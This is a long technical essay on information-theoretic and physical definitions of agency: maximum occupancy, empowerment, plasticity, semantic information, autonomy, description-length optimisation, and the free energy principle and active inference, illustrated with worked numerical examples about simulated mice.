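More cautious active inference agents lived longer. They survived 4,883 steps on average at d = 10, compared with 539 at d = 0.5. However, the agents at d = 10 spent 99.8% of their time on one source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that no setting of d matched the maximum occupancy agent's combination of exploration and survival.

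The result partly reflects the settings chosen for the competing agents. The active inference agent's preferences imply a penalty for death of about 1,382, but the experiment used 100 because the higher value made the agent live longer and explore much less. The experiment also included an empowerment agent, which seeks places where its actions have the most influence on what it will observe. It stayed near one source, but it looked only five steps ahead and the sources were eight steps apart, so this is weak evidence about empowerment in general.

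### An agent or a gas?

Unlike a gas spreading through a room, the simulated agents give up entropy now to have more later. A hungry agent goes straight to the food and wanders only after eating. A gas molecule's movement depends on its present position, velocity and collisions. If there were a trap behind a hole in the wall, molecules would still pass through the hole at the same rate, whereas an agent that knew about the trap would turn back. Wissner-Gross and Freer draw a similar contrast for their particle in a box. If it merely diffused, its average position would drift towards the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

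Particles can form a pattern without foresight, so the pattern alone does not show foresight. Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, simulated random walkers on a square grid that moved only into empty neighbouring squares and stopped when they touched at least two others. They gathered into long chains. Walkers placed at random had to fill about 59% of the grid before a connected cluster crossed it, but 46% was enough after they had moved around. Andrecut attributes this to an entropic force, but no walker looked ahead. An experimenter can test whether a system responds to its future options only by changing those options and seeing whether its present behaviour changes.

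### The hidden preference for survival

Unlike a gas, the simulated agents look ahead, but they avoid death only because of how the models represent it. At every step, a living agent with nine actions gains log 9, or 2.20, minus its KL divergence from uniform choice, while a dead agent gains nothing. If every living state has nine actions, maximising entropy is therefore the same as maximising a reward of 2.20 for each step of life, minus a penalty for departing from uniform choice.

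If the model gave the dead agent nine actions that have no effect, then with w = 0 it could keep choosing among them at random, so dying would not reduce its entropy. The best policy would be a random walk, and the agent would have no reason to eat.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, makes a related argument from physics. Real death breaks down the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, which raises the entropy of the whole, so other things being equal, death should attract an agent that maximises entropy. Suppose the fall from the ledge leaves remains that take one of ten equally likely arrangements at each step. The agent on safe ground gains log 2 per step, and death now brings w log 10. If w is above 0.30, the agent steps off more often than not.

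A defender can answer that the remains take no actions, so their entropy should not count. The usual setting of w = 0 excludes it. Kiefer argues that this answer relies on a prior division of the world into the agent's actions and everything else. An agent that values only the variety of its own actions must stay alive to act, so the division adds a survival constraint. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept that the treatment of terminal states does implicitly what active inference does with explicit preferences.

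This makes a definition of agency circular. If an agent is whatever maximises the entropy of its own actions, one has to know which events are its actions, and therefore where the agent is, before applying the definition. One could first identify agents in some other way. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) describes a minimal agent as an open, localised physical system with sensors and internal records of what has happened to it. The agent needs a source of low entropy because its memory must start in a known state before it can store anything reliably. This description excludes a gas, which keeps no such records, but it does not require the agent to maximise anything.

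### Do these agents have goals?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that their agents' behaviour looks "genuinely goal-directed" to the human eye, although nobody gave the agents a goal such as eating. On Dennett's view, the agents do have goals if ascribing them helps predict what they do. If every living state again has nine actions and there is no discounting, an observer who assumes that the agent values each step of life at 1 can predict its choices exactly using a softmax policy with β = 2.20. By this standard, survival is one of the agent's goals even though it appears nowhere in the formula.

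The answer is more qualified under Kenton and colleagues' test, which is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. In the grid simulations, a program solves the value equation for a known world, and the agent follows the resulting policy. If someone moved the food without updating the policy, the agent would keep returning to the old corner. The program would adapt if given a new description of the world, so it passes the test more clearly than the finished policy does.

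An experimenter could test whether an agent values options or only survival by offering it two equally safe rooms, one with two actions and one with nine. An agent that values only survival and is penalised for departing from random behaviour would have no preference. With γ = 0.9 and w = 0, an entropy-maximising agent would choose the room with nine actions almost every time.

It would do so even if the extra actions were levers connected to nothing. As with the ten paraphrases of one reply, the number of options depends on what the modeller treats as a separate action. Many things that people call agents also deliberately close off their own futures. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend its hive usually dies, and a person who keeps a promise gives up the option of breaking it. To count them as entropy maximisers, one would have to include other futures, perhaps the hive's or those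 that a reputation for honesty makes possible. With enough freedom to choose which futures count, one could describe almost any behaviour as maximising entropy.

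## How do these accounts relate to definitions of agency as information flow?

An agent that maximises the entropy of its own actions prefers a room full of levers even if the levers do nothing. Empowerment avoids this by counting only the differences that an agent's actions can make to what it later perceives. Several other definitions also treat agency as a flow of information between a system and its surroundings, and most need no utility function.

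### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) suggests that animals might share one universal utility function, which favours situations where they have more influence. This function could guide an animal during its own lifetime, whereas evolution adapts animals mainly through deaths, which are too few to provide much feedback. The paper compares the function to "mobility" in the board game Othello, the number of moves a player has available. Counting moves is not enough in general, however, because two actions may have the same result, and the result of an action may be uncertain.

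They therefore treat an action as a message that the agent sends through the world to its own senses. The mutual information between actions A and later observations O measures how much of the message arrives:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O|A)

Here H(O|A) is the average entropy of the observation once the action is known. The result depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment is the highest value that any distribution over actions can give, which information theorists call the channel capacity. The table gives empowerment in bits for an agent with four actions.

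| What the actions do | H(O) | H(O\|A) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four distinct results | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two of the four results coincide | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Each works half the time, otherwise a random result | 2 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| Always a random result | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When two of the four results are the same, the agent can choose among only three outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 3. Similarly, levers that do nothing add at most one outcome, "nothing happens", however many there are.

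The last row has as much variety as the first, but the agent controls none of it. A maximum occupancy agent that values unpredictable surroundings would still value that situation. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* points out that giving the entropy of the next state a negative weight brings maximum occupancy close to empowerment, because the agent then seeks varied actions with predictable results. The approximation fails for the dead levers. Pulling four of them at random scores 2 bits, because the actions are varied and the result is perfectly predictable, but empowerment is zero.

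An agent can also look several steps ahead, treating a sequence of actions as one message. If nothing in the world is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) applies this formula to states, observations and the channels between them. On an open grid, an agent making two moves has 16 possible sequences but can reach only 9 squares, so its empowerment is 3.17 bits. In a corner, where moves into a wall have no effect, it can reach 6 squares and has 2.58 bits. Counting sequences instead of squares would give 4 bits in both places.

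What counts as distinct depends on the agent's senses. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right if the reader feels the hands move, but not if the reader perceives only the new page. The difference doesn't have to be useful. In another of their examples, an animal living in darkness has more empowerment if it keeps both its eyes and the ability to make a flash it can see, whether or not the flash helps it. The measure therefore excludes levers that do nothing but includes levers that switch on a light that serves no purpose.

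An agent can also be wrong about its influence. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent expects. A mouse that believes a broken lever works has more subjective than objective empowerment.

### Two mice in the same room

Two mice in the same room can have the same empowerment but very different scores for maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. One mouse moves at random and the other always goes to the cheese. Each sees where the cheese is, moves left or right, and then perceives where it has ended up. Both can choose between two outcomes, so both have an empowerment of 1 bit. For the goal of getting cheese, the random mouse has a MEG score of 0 and the other has a score of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats.

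Empowerment is the same because it depends on the room and the mouse's body, not on what the mouse does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that an empowerment-seeking agent does not follow the action distribution that achieves the capacity. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls it "a device for scoring the state". High empowerment is therefore not evidence that a system has a goal.

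A system can still have empowerment as its goal. A mouse that always leaves a narrow tunnel for an open room may be seeking empowerment. An observer could test this by calculating MEG with the empowerment of each place as the utility function.

### Plasticity, or influence in the other direction

A system that affects its surroundings but never responds to them is a poor candidate for an agent. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) therefore add plasticity, a measure of how much a system's observations influence its actions.

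Mutual information cannot serve here because it is symmetric. It has the same value whether a mouse follows a moving light or the light follows the mouse. Abel and colleagues use directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much information the actions so far provide about the newest observation, beyond what earlier observations provided. Exchanging the roles of actions and observations, with a suitable shift in timing, gives the flow in the other direction. Massey and Massey proved that the two flows add up to the total mutual information. Abel and colleagues generalise the formula to any two stretches of time, so one can measure, for example, how much a learner's first hour of experience affects its actions in the second hour.

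For a particular agent in a particular environment, plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions, and empowerment is the directed information from actions to observations. Plasticity can also be defined as the maximum over a set of possible environments, and empowerment as the maximum over a set of possible agents. If all agents are allowed, the maximum empowerment is a version of the capacity above in which the agent can respond to what it sees along the way. The table gives both versions of empowerment, in bits, for mice in the cheese room.

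| Mouse | Empowerment, best possible mouse | Empowerment, this mouse | Plasticity | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always goes left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Directed information measures influence that earlier observations could not have predicted. It is zero for the mouse that always finds the cheese, even though the mouse moves itself, because anyone who has seen where the cheese is already knows where the mouse will go. The same holds for every deterministic agent.

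In each row, this mouse's empowerment and its plasticity add up to the entropy of its moves, which cannot exceed 1 bit. Abel and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. When both quantities are measured over the same period, their sum cannot exceed the most information that either the actions or the observations could hold, so an agent cannot maximise both at once. They illustrate this with a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and chance controls the light, so a mouse can learn about the chance process. In the rightmost room, the lever fully controls the light, so a mouse cannot learn anything from the light. An agent can still observe first and act later, because the limit applies only within the same period.

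### Does having both make a system an agent?

Abel and colleagues conjecture that an input-output system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. They leave a full analysis to later work, and whether the conjecture holds depends on which version of empowerment one uses.

If the definition uses each mouse's own empowerment, the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time counts as an agent, but the mouse that never misses does not. An ordinary thermostat does not count either, but it would if its switch sometimes stuck at random. If the definition instead uses the best possible agent's empowerment, the mouse that never misses counts as an agent. The random mouse and the mouse that always goes left do not, because neither responds to anything. But the thermostat now counts whether or not its switch sticks.

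Both versions of the conjecture also have trouble telling an agent from its environment. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In a game of poker, Alice's observations are Bob's actions, so how much Bob influences Alice is also how much she responds to him. This symmetry is reasonable when both are people. But if a mouse has some plasticity and some empowerment, so does the room around it, and by the conjecture the room is an agent too. The conjecture therefore needs another way to decide which of the two is the agent.

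Plasticity is also zero in any environment where nothing is random, which Abel and colleagues acknowledge may seem puzzling. They explain that such an environment could not have turned out differently, so there is nothing for the agent to respond to. Including environments that an experimenter has altered can avoid this result, much as Kenton and colleagues test whether a system would adapt.

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, show how to find a policy that maximises a step-by-step version of plasticity:

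V(s,a) = max E[log (π(a'|s,a,s') / q(a'|s,a)) + γV(s',a')]

Here s' and a' are the next state and action, and q is the probability of the next action averaged over the states that might follow. The expected value of the logarithm is the mutual information between the next state and the next action. They prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that some deterministic policy always achieves it. The soft Bellman equation, by contrast, rewards randomness in the agent's choice, so its best policy is random.

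In a world with two states and two actions, the best policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and, like any deterministic policy, had no empowerment. In a larger world, the agent could cross a bridge either to a room where it could move freely or to one where every action sent it to a random square, and it chose the random room. Maximising plasticity alone therefore produces an agent whose actions are determined by chance. Lucas and Precup hope to combine their method with rewards and empowerment. They also note that their equation does not exactly match directed information, because policies with the same value can differ in total plasticity.

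### Information a system needs to persist

Neither empowerment nor plasticity distinguishes important information from trivia. A mouse could respond equally strongly to a snake and to the colour of the wallpaper. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that it needs to keep existing. To find this information, one scrambles some of the correlations between the system and its environment and works out how well the system would then maintain itself.

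Suppose a mouse's brain holds one bit about which of two burrows contains a snake and one bit about the colour of the wallpaper. Scrambling the bit about the colour doesn't affect the mouse's chance of survival, but scrambling the bit about the snake lowers it from 100% to 50%, so only the bit about the snake is semantic information.

Information can also have a negative value. A mouse that follows the smell of cheese into a trap would have lived longer without that information, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard such cases as misrepresentation. Unlike mutual information, their measure also distinguishes the system from its surroundings. The mouse's brain and the snake's location carry equal information about each other, but their measure depends on whether the mouse survives.

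Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to measures that use a goal assigned from outside the system, because the information then has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. MEG is open to this objection when the observer supplies the utility function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also reject explanations based on natural selection, because these depend on a system's history and do not apply to newly designed organisms. They suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for autonomous agency.

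These information-flow definitions use persistence as their criterion, but applying it still requires choices. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review, explains that one can define persistence as keeping the system's own entropy low or as avoiding a state that resembles death. It describes a test in which researchers added noise to a simulated forager's senses to find out which correlations it needed, using the foraging model from *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023). One must also decide what has to persist. For example, information that leads a honeybee to sting an intruder has negative value for the bee but may have positive value for the hive.

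*Causal Leverage Density* (2024) gives survival no special role and treats information as meaningful if it has causal power over a system's future. This definition also covers technological and non-living systems, but it weakens the link with agency, since information can affect a system's future without serving any of the system's purposes.

### Autonomy as self-determination

Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues define autonomy by how far a system determines its own next state. Their measure, published in *Autonomy* (2008), is

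I(next state; present state | history of the environment)

Suppose a mouse is either resting or exploring, each half the time, and stays in the same mood from one minute to the next with probability 0.9, regardless of its surroundings. Its present mood provides 0.53 bits of information about the next one. If its mood instead follows the light in the room, the measure is zero, because the history of the light already explains the mood. The measure is also zero for a mouse whose mood changes entirely at random, because its present mood does not help determine the next one.

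This formula works if the system cannot affect its environment. If the mouse controls the light, conditioning on the light would remove the mouse's own contribution, so Ay and colleagues use the plain mutual information between successive states. Most animals both affect their environment and respond to it, so correlations alone do not show whether the animal or the environment caused an effect. *Autonomy* resolves this with a causal version of the measure, which requires knowing how the system and its environment interact. A problem remains when an effect depends on both jointly, because neither alone is responsible for it.

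*Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009) reports that its measure of autonomy is closely related to memory. This limits the measure as a definition of agency. For example, a switch that was equally likely to start on or off, and that nobody touches, preserves one bit perfectly, so it counts as autonomous by this measure.

### Optimisation as compression

The measures above describe what a system influences or retains. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) instead describes pursuing a goal as making the world easier to encode. An efficient code gives probable states short descriptions, and a state of probability p needs −log₂ p bits on average when one encodes many states together.

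Given a utility function U over a finite set of states, choose a target distribution

q(x) = exp(αU(x)) / Z

where α is any positive number and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Then −log q(x) = log Z − αU(x). Each gain in utility shortens the description by a proportional amount, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected length of a description in this code.

If cheese is worth +1, no cheese is worth −1, and α is log 2, the target gives cheese a probability of 0.8. "Cheese" then takes 0.32 bits to describe and "no cheese" takes 2.32. The expected length is a cross-entropy, which splits into the entropy of the actual outcomes and their KL divergence from the target:

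| Mouse's success rate | Entropy | KL divergence from target | Expected length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

In this example, the world becomes more predictable as the mouse gets better. This is the opposite of the maximum occupancy principle, although the target distribution has the same exponential form as a softmax policy. The best mouse does not match the target, since matching it exactly means missing the cheese one time in five. One commenter observed that an agent with full control would always reduce the entropy to zero. Johnswentworth agreed, but replied that the divergence still determines which state the agent chooses. Optimising amounts to matching the target only if the entropy is held constant, and he shows that adding extra variables to the description can always hold it constant.

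Optimising does not always make the world more predictable, either. Another commenter raised the case of someone who wants a wall full of pigeonholes, which can take many more forms than a smooth wall. Johnswentworth replied that the code can still assign longer descriptions to smooth walls than to walls with pigeonholes. Suppose the target gives the smooth wall a probability of 1 in 1,000 and divides the rest equally among eight patterns of holes. Replacing the smooth wall with a randomly chosen pattern raises the entropy from 0 to 3 bits but shortens the description from about 10 bits to about 3. The description gets shorter only because the code already assigns shorter descriptions to what the agent wants.

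Commenters also objected that some utility functions have no upper limit, while no description can be shorter than zero bits. If every extra paperclip is worth as much as the last, the probabilities cannot sum to 1. Johnswentworth leaves them unnormalised and compares only differences in length, which still rank the outcomes correctly, although the lengths are then no longer literal numbers of bits.

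A different objection concerns the amount of compression. Someone who likes three-quarters of the states that 100 bits can describe only needs to narrow the possibilities to 99.58 bits. Johnswentworth considers this a strength, because such a broad target is easy to hit. The commenter replied that the number of bits does not measure effort either. Placing ten heavy rocks in the top row of a wall of pigeonholes takes more work than placing them in the bottom row, but narrows the possibilities by the same amount. Johnswentworth suggested including the energy used, since it could have served other purposes. The commenter answered that using stored energy turns it into heat, which has far more possible states, so including it could reverse the result.

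The identity holds for any utility function, so it does not show which systems have one. It also does not require an agent, since, as Johnswentworth notes, the world can move towards a target without a separate optimiser. A commenter described his larger aim as proving that systems which steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contain a world model and a search process, and offered $5,000 for a proof. Such a theorem would connect this description of outcomes to what happens inside an agent.

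### Which definitions need a goal?

| Measure | Needs a goal? | Depends on what the system actually does? |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment as a capacity | No | No |
| Plasticity | No | Yes |
| Semantic information | No, but needs a criterion of persistence | Yes |
| Autonomy | No | Yes |
| Description length | Yes, in the form of a target | Yes, through the outcomes |
| MEG | Yes, or a set of candidate goals | Yes |

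A positive MEG implies a kind of empowerment. MEG is zero when every policy has the same expected utility, so a mouse that scores above zero for cheese must be able to affect whether it gets any. Its actions can therefore carry information about the cheese, provided that we take into account what the mouse sees. If we ignore where the cheese is, moving left and moving right each succeed half the time, and the channel capacity is zero. Klyubin and colleagues also require the agent to perceive the result. Someone who leaves money to a charity in their will can be strongly directed towards an outcome they will never perceive, so they have no empowerment over it in this sense.

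The converse is false, as the random mouse shows. MEG and plasticity do not imply each other either. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always goes left has an MEG of 1 bit for cheese but zero plasticity, because it does not respond to anything. A mouse that turns left at a green light and right at a red one has a plasticity of 1 bit, but its MEG for cheese is zero if the light is unrelated to where the cheese is.

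A system can have semantic information without acting on it. A white coat makes a hare harder for predators to see in snow, so randomly reassigning coat colours across surroundings would shorten hares' lives. The coat therefore carries information that helps the hare survive, although the hare does nothing with it.

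## Is the free energy principle a maximum-entropy theory of agents?

The free energy principle begins by separating a mouse from the room around it. If having both plasticity and empowerment makes something an agent, the room is as much an agent as the mouse. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to anything that keeps its structure over time. A live mouse keeps its temperature and blood sugar within narrow ranges, so values outside those ranges would be surprising. According to the principle, anything that persists in this way behaves as if it had a probabilistic model of its surroundings and acted to avoid surprises.

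### Inside, outside and the boundary

The principle separates a system from its surroundings with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the influence between them. A mouse's blanket has sensory states, which respond to the outside and affect the inside, and active states, which do the reverse. For anyone who knows the state of the blanket, the inside provides no further information about the outside:

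p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

Suppose the smell comes from the cheese's side 80% of the time, and the mouse's brain registers the smell correctly 90% of the time. The brain then matches the position of the cheese on 74% of trials. But when the smell comes from the left, the brain registers "left" 90% of the time wherever the cheese is, so the smell accounts for the whole correlation between the brain and the cheese.

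Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues explain in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) how this lets an observer interpret internal states as beliefs. When the smell comes from the left, the most likely brain state is "left" and the cheese is most likely on the left, so the observer can take that brain state to represent the belief that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8. This works only if each boundary state has a different most likely internal state, so it fails for a mouse whose brain usually registers "left" whatever it smells. By "belief" they mean only a probability distribution, and they claim only that the system looks as if it is making inferences.

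### Variational free energy

To find the 0.8 by Bayes' rule, start with even odds. The probability of cheese on the left and a smell from the left is 0.4, and that of cheese on the right and a smell from the left is 0.1. Dividing 0.4 by their sum gives 0.8. In larger problems there are too many possibilities to add up. One can instead try out a belief q and adjust it to lower its variational free energy:

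F(q) = Σ q(s) log [q(s) / p(s, o)]

Here o is the observation and s is the hidden state. The free energy F equals the surprise of o plus the KL divergence of q from the exact posterior p(s | o).

| Belief that the cheese is on the left | Surprise of the smell | KL divergence | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

F is never lower than the surprise, and equals it when the belief is exactly right. Perception lowers F by changing the belief, and action can lower it by changing what the mouse observes. Describing behaviour this way is called active inference.

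### Two kinds of free energy

Variational free energy can also be written as an energy minus an entropy. If the energy of a state is −log p(s, o), the best belief in the example has an average energy of 1.19 and an entropy of 0.50, and the difference is 0.69. This resembles free energy from constraints, which Ortega and Braun use to describe the resources used in deciding. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, show that replacing p(s, o) with exp(βU) turns one formula into the other. For the agent with actions worth 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials sum to 8.606. The lowest variational free energy is therefore −log 8.606, or −2.15, and dividing by β gives the same −2.58 as before.

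Gottwald and Braun nevertheless consider the two quantities distinct. Free energy from constraints starts with a known average, such as the 1.5 that this agent earns. The average determines β, and the constraint explains why the probabilities are exponential. Variational free energy starts with a list of positive numbers, such as 0.4 and 0.1, that must be rescaled to sum to 1. It uses no known average, and entropy appears only because the logarithm of a ratio splits into two terms. The same belief would also minimize other measures of error. One can always invent an energy and a β that reproduce the numbers, but this does not explain why either should exist.

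### Is the principle equivalent to maximising entropy?

Ramstead and colleagues argue that the free energy principle and constrained entropy maximisation are two views of the same process. The free energy principle describes the beliefs that a system's internal states encode about its surroundings, while entropy maximisation describes an outside observer's beliefs about the system. Swapping internal with external states, and free energy with constrained entropy, turns one account into the other.

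Their argument constrains the system's own average surprise. Suppose the system has a steady state, in which the probability p(x) of each state x stays constant. The surprise of a state is then −log p(x), which they call the system's ontological potential because it specifies which states are typical of that kind of thing. The distribution p has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same average potential.

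This is true of any distribution that gives every state a positive probability. For the coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the average potential is the coin's entropy, 0.50 nats, and no distribution with that average has a higher entropy. Writing down this constraint requires already knowing the probabilities, whereas Jaynes's observer worked them out from the known average of a die. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) links variational inference to maximum entropy in the same way, using the average of −log p(o, x) as the constraint. The equivalence is therefore not evidence that organisms maximise entropy. As in Jaynes's original argument, the entropy belongs to the observer's description of the system.

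### From states to paths

A steady state specifies how often a system visits each state, but not how it moves between them. Suppose a mouse has two burrows and changes burrow in 10% of minutes. It spends half its time in each, but so would a mouse that changed every other minute. An observer can distinguish the two mice using maximum calibre, Jaynes's extension of the maximum-entropy principle to whole paths. If the observer knows only the 10% average, maximum calibre assigns each path a probability proportional to exp(−λ × number of changes), with λ = log 9, or 2.20. Under this distribution, the mouse has a 10% chance of changing burrow in any minute, whatever it did before.

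If the observer already knows some physics, maximum calibre minimises the KL divergence from the paths that physics would lead them to expect:

q(path) ∝ p(path) exp(−λ × f(path))

Here f is the quantity whose average the observer knows. This has the same form as the path weights for the choice between a sure payment of 1 and a fair coin toss that pays 0 or 2. When used to model choice, it therefore has the same weakness, because it treats the agent as able to influence the coin. An observer who learned that payments had averaged more than 1 would be right to suspect luck, since every policy earns 1 on average, but an agent cannot choose how the coin lands. Maximum calibre is a method for inferring what happened, so using it to predict decisions requires holding the environment's probabilities fixed, as causal entropy does.

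### Classifying objects by their boundaries

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) combines maximum calibre with Markov blankets to define types of object. Two objects are of the same type if their boundaries behave the same way, whatever is inside them. The constraints in the maximum-calibre calculation apply to the boundary, and the resulting free energy is the ontological potential of that type.

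For agents, the argument has three steps:

1. The boundary consists of observations and actions, so its statistics give the joint probability of every sequence of both.
2. Dividing by the probability of what came before gives the probability of each action, which is the agent's policy. Agents with equal boundary statistics over paths therefore have equal policies.
3. Under the assumptions of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), agents with the same stationary boundary statistics also have the same reward function.

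Steps 1 and 2 need only the rules of probability. Suppose a mouse smells cheese on the left in 50% of trials, and in 40% of all trials it both smells cheese on the left and moves left. It then moves left with probability 0.8 when the smell comes from the left. But if the smell never comes from the right, the boundary statistics do not determine how the mouse would respond to a smell from the right. Beck and Ramstead point out that these statistics also include the environment's responses to the mouse, so the type depends on the environment.

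Step 3 depends on the softmax assumption. Behaviour alone does not distinguish β from the scale of the rewards, so two mice with identical boundaries can value cheese differently. IRL assigns them the same reward only because it fixes β by convention and assumes both follow a softmax policy. Even then, other rewards can fit the same behaviour. So the step shows that an observer using the same method on the same data will infer the same reward, but not that the two mice want the same thing.

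Beck and Ramstead also treat an equal rate of reward as a weaker kind of equivalence, corresponding to equal stationary boundary statistics. Equal statistics imply equal rates if reward depends only on actions and observations, but the converse is false. The lopsided mouse, which does better when the cheese is on the left, earns as much on average as the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on both sides, yet their boundary statistics differ. Assuming that every agent follows the maximum-entropy policy for its level of success would rule out the lopsided mouse in advance.

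### Expected free energy

Variational free energy measures how well a belief fits an observation that has already occurred. To choose an action, an agent has to consider observations it has not yet made. Active inference uses another quantity for this, the expected free energy G, which is the sum of two terms:

G = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the KL divergence of predicted outcomes from a distribution of preferred outcomes. Ambiguity is the average entropy of observations when the hidden state is known. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G), which is a softmax rule with β = 1 and −G as the value.

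Despite the softmax form, G can favour different actions from those that maximise expected utility. Suppose a mouse's preferred distribution gives cheese a probability of 0.8. One lever always drops cheese and another does so 80% of the time. The table uses the version of expected free energy that Gottwald and Braun examine, which defines risk over observations.

| | Sure lever | 80% lever | Probability of choosing the sure lever |
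|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, as log preferred probability | −0.22 | −0.50 | 0.57 |
| G, if the cheese is a hidden state that the mouse then sees | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| G, if the only hidden state is which lever is down | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

In the second row, the mouse prefers the unreliable lever because its outcomes match the preferred distribution exactly. In the third row, the levers work just as before, but the cheese is a random observation in the model, so its entropy counts as ambiguity and cancels the advantage. This happens because −G equals expected utility plus the information that the observation provides about the hidden state. Seeing whether the cheese has arrived provides 0.50 nats in the second row and nothing in the third. The entropy of outcomes is therefore part of the agent's aim, and how much it counts depends on where the modeller places the randomness.

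Gottwald and Braun also object that expected free energy (G) does not follow from variational free energy. In the most common version of active inference, researchers add G to the model by hand, so perception and action minimise different quantities. In another version, researchers multiply the preferred distribution directly into the model. Gottwald and Braun show that this second version is a form of control as inference, so an exact solution would again choose the fair gamble with probability 0.61.

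### Deriving agency from physics

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, try to derive expected free energy from physical assumptions instead of adding it. They start with one probability distribution P over everything that may happen to an agent and its environment. They interpret the probabilities of external events and observations given an action as the agent's predictions, and the probabilities without that condition as its preferences. They then assume that the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed description of its environment determines everything it observes and does. People qualify, in their view, because they are large enough to obey classical mechanics. From this they derive

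−log P(action) = G(action)

so actions with a lower expected free energy are more probable.

The derivation is valid but shows less about agency than it seems to. Suppose a mouse goes left with probability 0.8, so the left side of the equation is 0.22. Learning that the mouse will go left rules out every history of the environment in which it goes right and multiplies the probability of the others by 1/0.8. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the original is log(1/0.8), also 0.22. The same calculation works for a stone that rolls left 80% of the time, whose "preferences" are then just a forecast of what will happen.

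The assumption of precision also removes the ambiguity term. If the environment determines what the agent observes, the observation has zero entropy once the environment is known. Ambiguity can be positive if a modeller describes the environment in less detail, but then the derivation no longer applies. The derivation therefore gives no physical reason to expect agents to avoid ambiguity.

Da Costa and colleagues illustrate their account with a T-shaped maze. One of the two top arms pays $1,000 for each step spent there, and the other takes away $1,000. A cue in the bottom arm shows which is which. The agent has two moves. Checking the cue first guarantees $1,000, while trying a top arm at once earns either $2,000 or nothing, which also averages $1,000. The active inference agent checks the cue, as most people do. The reward-maximising agent they compare it with picks its first move at random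 and may waste it by staying in the middle.

This comparison handicaps the reward maximiser, which considers only the immediate reward of its first move. If it planned both moves, it would never stay in the middle, although it would be indifferent between the cue and the gamble. Raising the loss to $1,001 would make it choose the cue. Da Costa and colleagues' explanation of the other agent's choice is also doubtful. They attribute the choice partly to the cue's lower ambiguity, but in the maze they describe, the agent's location and the reward's position together determine every observation, so by their formula the ambiguity is zero everywhere.

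### Does the mathematics apply to real systems?

Critics have questioned the derivation and scope of the free energy principle. Ramstead and colleagues accept that a 2021 technical critique by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai may undermine the original proof that internal states perform approximate Bayesian inference. They recommend no longer citing that proof and rely on a newer one that uses different mathematics.

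In 2022 Aguilera and colleagues studied simple linear systems, which Ramstead and colleagues compare to coupled springs with friction. Aguilera's group found that Markov blankets were hard to construct in these systems and that the gradients of free energy gave little information about how the systems moved. Ramstead and colleagues reply that the most likely outside state never changes in these systems, so there is nothing for the inside to track. They add that blankets become almost certain as systems grow, citing a proof for a broad class of large, sparsely connected systems. They also note that even a teaspoon of water contains about 10²³ molecules.

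Beck and Ramstead are less confident about blankets in the steady state, writing that they rarely occur even in systems where the inside and outside don't directly influence each other. They prefer to define blankets over paths, which requires no steady state and also covers things that move or exchange matter. They argue that anyone who knows the boundary's whole history can treat the inside and outside as two independent systems that the boundary drives.

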